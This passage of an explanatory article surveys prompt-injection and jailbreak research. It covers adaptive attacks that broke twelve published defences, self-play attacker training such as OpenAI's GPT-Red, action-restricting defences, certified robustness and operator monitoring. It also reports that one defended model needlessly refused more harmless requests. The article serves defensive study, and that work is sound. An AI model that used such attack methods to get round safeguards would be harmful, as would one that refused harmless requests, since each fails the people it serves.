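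If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79 per cent after eight attempts and nearly 100 per cent after 200. The slower rise suggests that some test cases were much harder than others, so an attacker who fails repeatedly has probably met a hard one. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent, this result rules out only success rates above about 1.5 per cent per attempt.

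People also share jailbreaks on social media, and researchers collect successful attacks in public datasets, which help both attackers and defenders. When a company keeps its model's weights private, attackers have less information than the exploiters trained against KataGo had. They can see the model's replies, but someone who plants text on a web page may see only whether the attack worked. Attackers can study models with published weights as closely as they like.

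### Twelve defences, retested

Nobody has proved that every practical language model has an attack that beats it, so the evidence has to come from tests, as it did in Go. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally used a fixed set of old attacks or automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested.

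Nasr and colleagues instead developed attacks against each defence, using automated search, attacker models that learned from their own results, and an online contest with more than 500 participants. The table shows the results of the automated attacks on five of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
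| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate filter to block suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the agent's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and 2 per cent against Meta SecAlign. Zhan, Fang and colleagues got similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences for agents.

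MELON depends partly on a secret, so it resembles a bot that tries to hide its strategy. Keeping the design secret reduced the attackers' success rate only from 95 to 76 per cent. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game keeps its guaranteed expected payoff even if the opponent knows the strategy.

On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the contest participants together broke every case. The comparison is uneven because there were hundreds of participants and only one search method. But the result matches a pattern from games, in which a developer's own tests find nothing and the public then finds a way to win.

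These results are strong evidence that the original tests overstated how well the defences worked. They are weaker evidence about what ordinary attackers could do, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. The study tested whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker and did not measure how much effort an attack needs.

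### Open-ended inputs and no agreed score

A Go program's opponent can only make legal moves, but someone attacking a language model can write anything, in any language, and can hide the text in a picture if the model accepts pictures. The text doesn't have to serve any other purpose, so ordinary users would hardly ever write it. Tests on ordinary tasks will therefore miss it, much as tests against good Go players missed the ring attack.

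Judging who won is also harder than in a game. The 12 defences had different aims, so Nasr and colleagues had to test them differently, and the resulting percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, but attackers can fool that model too, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

Jailbreaking does not fit the zero-sum model either. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) explain that if training rewards an attacking model whenever the defending model gives a bad answer, the attacker may learn to make the defender produce gibberish. The defender then gets little practice against real jailbreaks. They therefore reward the attacker only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful.

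The game still has an equilibrium, but it is not zero-sum, so a model that is safe from this attacker may not be safe from someone who wants to cause damage in another way.

Average results can also hide the damage from a single failure. A Go program that won 9,999 of 10,000 games would have an excellent record, but an agent that resists 9,999 malicious emails and obeys one may have sent its user's passwords to a stranger. An agent that refused every request would avoid this but be useless, so tests of a defence also have to measure how much useful work the agent can still do.

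### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

It is hardest to judge whether finding one attack takes less effort than closing all of them. Defenders would not need to find every kind of attack if a model could generalize from a limited number of them. Paulus and colleagues tried to achieve this with AdvGame, a method that trains separate attacking and defending models at the same time. The attacker rewrites requests, the defender answers them, and a third model judges which of two answers is better. Each training run took at most two days on 16 graphics processors.

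The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, before and after this training. PAIR, TAP and GCG are existing automated attacks. PAIR and TAP produce readable text, while GCG's output is often unreadable.

| Attack | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection (HarmBench) | 31.6 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
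| PAIR | 45.0 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 24.4 |

The defenders kept most of their general ability. But on one test of harmless requests that can look harmful, the trained Llama model answered 69.9 per cent, down from 98.8 per cent. On a second such test it did slightly better than before, so it is unclear how much more often it would needlessly refuse users.

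Training the attacker alongside the defender made the defender safer than training against a fixed attacker. But the remaining success rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because Paulus and colleagues ran the three automated attacks with their default settings, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues criticise. Paulus and colleagues also designed their method only for readable attacks, which helps explain why GCG still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

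### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used the same basic idea on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model trained to find attacks, mainly prompt injections. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, along with a defending model and a goal for the attacker.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly have put text, such as one search result.
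3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something an outsider could not reach.
5. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker usually settled on a few kinds of attack. OpenAI therefore used a varied population of defenders, for much the same reason that DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one model often failed against others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's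 weaknesses.

In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. KataGo's exploiter, by contrast, became worse at beating an early version of KataGo as it learned to beat the latest one. GPT-Red therefore seems to have gained more general skill at attacking, as well as tricks that work on one opponent.

GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. In scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, it succeeded more often than the human contestants. After practising on a simulation, it also achieved all three of its goals against a real vending-machine business that an AI agent runs in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

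OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and tested the result in several ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole type of task left out of the training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks written by people for the contest | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |

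The middle row includes attacks that OpenAI had set aside because they worked so well against another model, so its rate of just over 50 per cent can't be applied to attacks in general. But it does show that the under 4 per cent result depends on the particular exercise. That result is also an average across attempts, so an attacker who can try many times may have a better chance of succeeding at least once.

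Wallace and colleagues point out that errors and ambiguities in some tests prevent any model from scoring 100 per cent. They also tested GPT-5.6 without the protections OpenAI normally puts around its models, so real attackers would probably succeed less often than GPT-Red did. But GPT-Red had less training with images, long conversations and jailbreaks. They describe robustness as "far from solved".

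### Results in recent system cards

Companies publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows few failures when attacks arrive directly in a chat but more when they arrive through tools and outside content. Attacks through outside content are more worrying for agents because the user may never see them.

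In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, resisted prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, although it performed much like earlier Claude models on agent safety overall.

These results suggest that newer models are improving, but they are not a common measure of how exploitable different models are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to prompt injection tests, where a low attack success rate may reflect a strong model or a weak attacker.

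### Attack and defence programs for robots

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a small study in which language models wrote attacks and defences as ordinary computer programs. The study used a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. In each of eight generations, five attacking programs faced one shared defence. The language models then saw the results and their opponents' code, and revised their own programs.

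The car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in 6. In the second generation, all five attacks stopped it from arriving in time. With the third generation's defence, the car reached the goal every time, but a fourth-generation attacker found a weakness in that defence and caused a crash.

The humanoid did worse. When it had no defence, 30 of 40 attacks stopped it from completing a three-metre walk. With the defence running, it completed the walk in only 11 of 90 trials against those attacks.

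The other ten attacks had not stopped the undefended robot, but the defended robot completed the walk in only 14 of 30 trials against them. It always completed the walk when the defence ran without an attack. The attacks and the defence may therefore together have caused failures that neither caused alone, which would fit the danger that a defence gives an opponent something new to manipulate. But each attack had only one trial against the undefended robot, so some attacks may have failed there by chance.

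The study followed only one sequence of eight generations for each robot, and both tasks were simple. It shows that revising a defence can fix one problem and create another, but it is too small to show how often this happens or whether the defence would eventually win.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Defenders can also accept that an attack will sometimes deceive the model, and limit the damage. A simple estimate of the expected harm is

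expected harm = attempts × chance of deceiving the agent × harm from each success

Suppose an agent that handles payments faces 10,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of stealing $1,000. The expected loss is $100,000. Training that cuts the success rate to 0.1 per cent reduces the loss to $10,000, but attackers who adapt may push the rate back up. If the agent instead needs the user's approval to pay more than $50, the expected loss at the original 1 per cent success rate is $5,000. If attackers become ten times as successful, it rises only to $50,000, provided they cannot get round the limit.

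Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, but none of these works mainly by restricting in advance what an agent may do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including four that do work mainly this way. The attacker is a language model that revises each attack over six rounds. It is told only how often each version succeeds, not which defence is in place. The table shows results for agents that use GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model.

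| Defence | Approach | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts what the agent may do | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time. Progent, another system that restricts the agent's actions, reduced that to 7.7 per cent. PIGuard would have looked perfect, and better than DRIFT, against the fixed attack alone, but DRIFT did better after six rounds of revisions to the attack.

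The difference was larger when users gave vague instructions. PIGuard let through 17.3 per cent of adaptive attacks when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2 per cent when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. A legitimate to-do list also consists of instructions, so a filter cannot easily separate them from an attacker's. DRIFT, Progent and a third system called ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request.

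These systems often achieved this by restricting the agent to reading information when the user's request did not say what to change. But an agent that can only read cannot complete most of a real to-do list. DRIFT lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini, and from 70.2 to 45.6 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, lowered it the most on four of the five models.

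Strong restrictions do not always make an agent much less useful. Progent and ROPE reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points, though some of the researchers also developed ROPE and so have an interest in its doing well. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed by between a quarter and a half.

Six rounds is not many, and a stronger attacker might do better against every defence. Nasr and colleagues reached a 71 per cent success rate against PIGuard, though in a different setting. But rewording an attack helps much less against a rule enforced outside the model. ROPE and CaMeL track where information came from, and can stop the agent from using a stranger's text to decide where to send money. According to Ma and colleagues, rewording alone cannot defeat these two systems if their rules are correct. Writing correct rules is difficult, though,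 and a rule that allows too much leaves a gap.

Restrictions also reduce the number of situations a defender has to prepare for, just as a checkers player's own moves limit the positions that player can face. If an agent has no way to delete files, its developer does not have to anticipate every text that might lead it to delete them.

### What a certificate guarantees

Trained attackers can show that a system is exploitable, but their failures cannot prove that it is safe. Certified robustness aims to provide such a proof for a limited set of attacks. For an image classifier F, an input x and a distance r, a certificate guarantees that

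F(x′) = F(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ < r

The classifier gives the same answer for every input x′ within distance r of the input x, including inputs that no attacker has thought of.

One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and uses the answer that comes up most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the most common answer has a share of at least p<sub>1</sub> and the runner-up at most p<sub>2</sub>, then

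r = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>1</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>2</sub>))

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90 and 10 per cent, r is about 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the attacker could change one pixel by almost 0.64, or 10,000 pixels by almost 0.0064 each, without changing the answer. The method estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

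Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users may read too much into such guarantees. A certificate does not show that the answer is correct or that nobody has already tampered with the input. A classifier that gives the same answer to every picture would receive a certificate for all of them. The guarantee also covers only the chosen kind of change, so a certificate for small changes in brightness may not cover a rotated picture. Calculating the bounds exactly takes too much computation for large, complex models.

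Distance is an even less useful measure for language. Removing the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can leave it unchanged. A certificate that covers small edits to one message does not protect against an attacker who writes a new one.

For agents, a guarantee about actions is more useful. For example, a reliable rule outside the model can block payments to any account the user has not approved, whatever the agent reads. This guarantee is also limited, because the agent could still pay the wrong amount to an approved account.

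### What operators can do

Companies that run models on their own servers can watch for attacks and respond to them. OpenAI says it protects against cyber abuse by training the model to refuse, running automatic classifiers, reviewing past activity, and working to disrupt attackers. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past such filters.

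Adding more filters does not necessarily multiply the protection. Three filters that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would together let through one attack in a thousand only if their failures were independent. Filters trained on similar examples may share a weakness, and an attacker can look for text that gets past all three. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against several protections combined.

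Operators can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose a jailbreak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding each time, and the operator bans an account after 20 attempts. An attacker with one account then has about a 2 per cent chance of success, and needs about 35 accounts for an even chance. This is a serious obstacle if each account needs a verified identity, but not if accounts are free.

Operators can ban users who attack the model, but bans do much less against prompt injection. The attacker's text reaches the agent through the user's own email or browsing, so the user is the victim and the attacker may have no account to ban.

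Monitoring can help after an attack becomes public. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and reviewed recent usage. SecurityWeek reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content. That is the company's own account, and such a review can find only misuse the company knows how to recognise. Still, the developer of a downloaded game bot usually cannot check past games even to that extent.

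An operator that finds a weakness can add a filter for all its users at once, but people who have downloaded a model may keep using an old version, as they do with KataGo. A quick repair also does not undo harm already done, so monitoring works best when the agent's actions are reversible or need approval.

Finally, operators can choose who gets access to a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Fewer people can therefore try to misuse Mythos, but Fable's safeguards still have to withstand attempts at misuse by the public.

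### Whether scaled self-play is closing the gap

GPT-5.6's results support the optimistic view that large-scale self-play is teaching models to resist attacks in general. OpenAI excluded one whole type of task, complex software work with many tools, from the model's training against prompt injection, but GPT-5.6 still resisted more than half of the attacks in this and every other held-out set. In GPT-Red's contest exercise, each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards did better than the last. Language models also learn about fraud and deception from ordinary text, so they may draw broader lessons from an attack than a program that has seen only Go.

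The other reading is that OpenAI is repeating the Go pattern at greater cost. OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, but GPT-Red still broke all of them up to GPT-5.5. Repairs to Go programs likewise stopped the latest exploiter but often failed to stop the next one.

The under 4 per cent result came from GPT-Red, the same attacker that had helped to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, which makes this a much harder test than replaying old attacks. But Wallace and colleagues do not report results for an attacker trained further against the finished model. In Go, such training defeated a repair that had looked perfect.

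OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which will then help train the next model. This cycle could continue for a long time without producing a model that withstands every new attacker. It could still improve security by making attacks too expensive for most people.

The two readings differ on how much computing a successful attack will need. If self-play is closing the gap, the computing needed to train a successful attacker should grow with each new model, and faster than the computing needed to train the defence. If the Go pattern is repeating, a moderate amount of further training should be enough for an attacker to break GPT-5.6 and its successors. Researchers could test this by training new attackers against each model with the same amount of computing and comparing how often they succeed.
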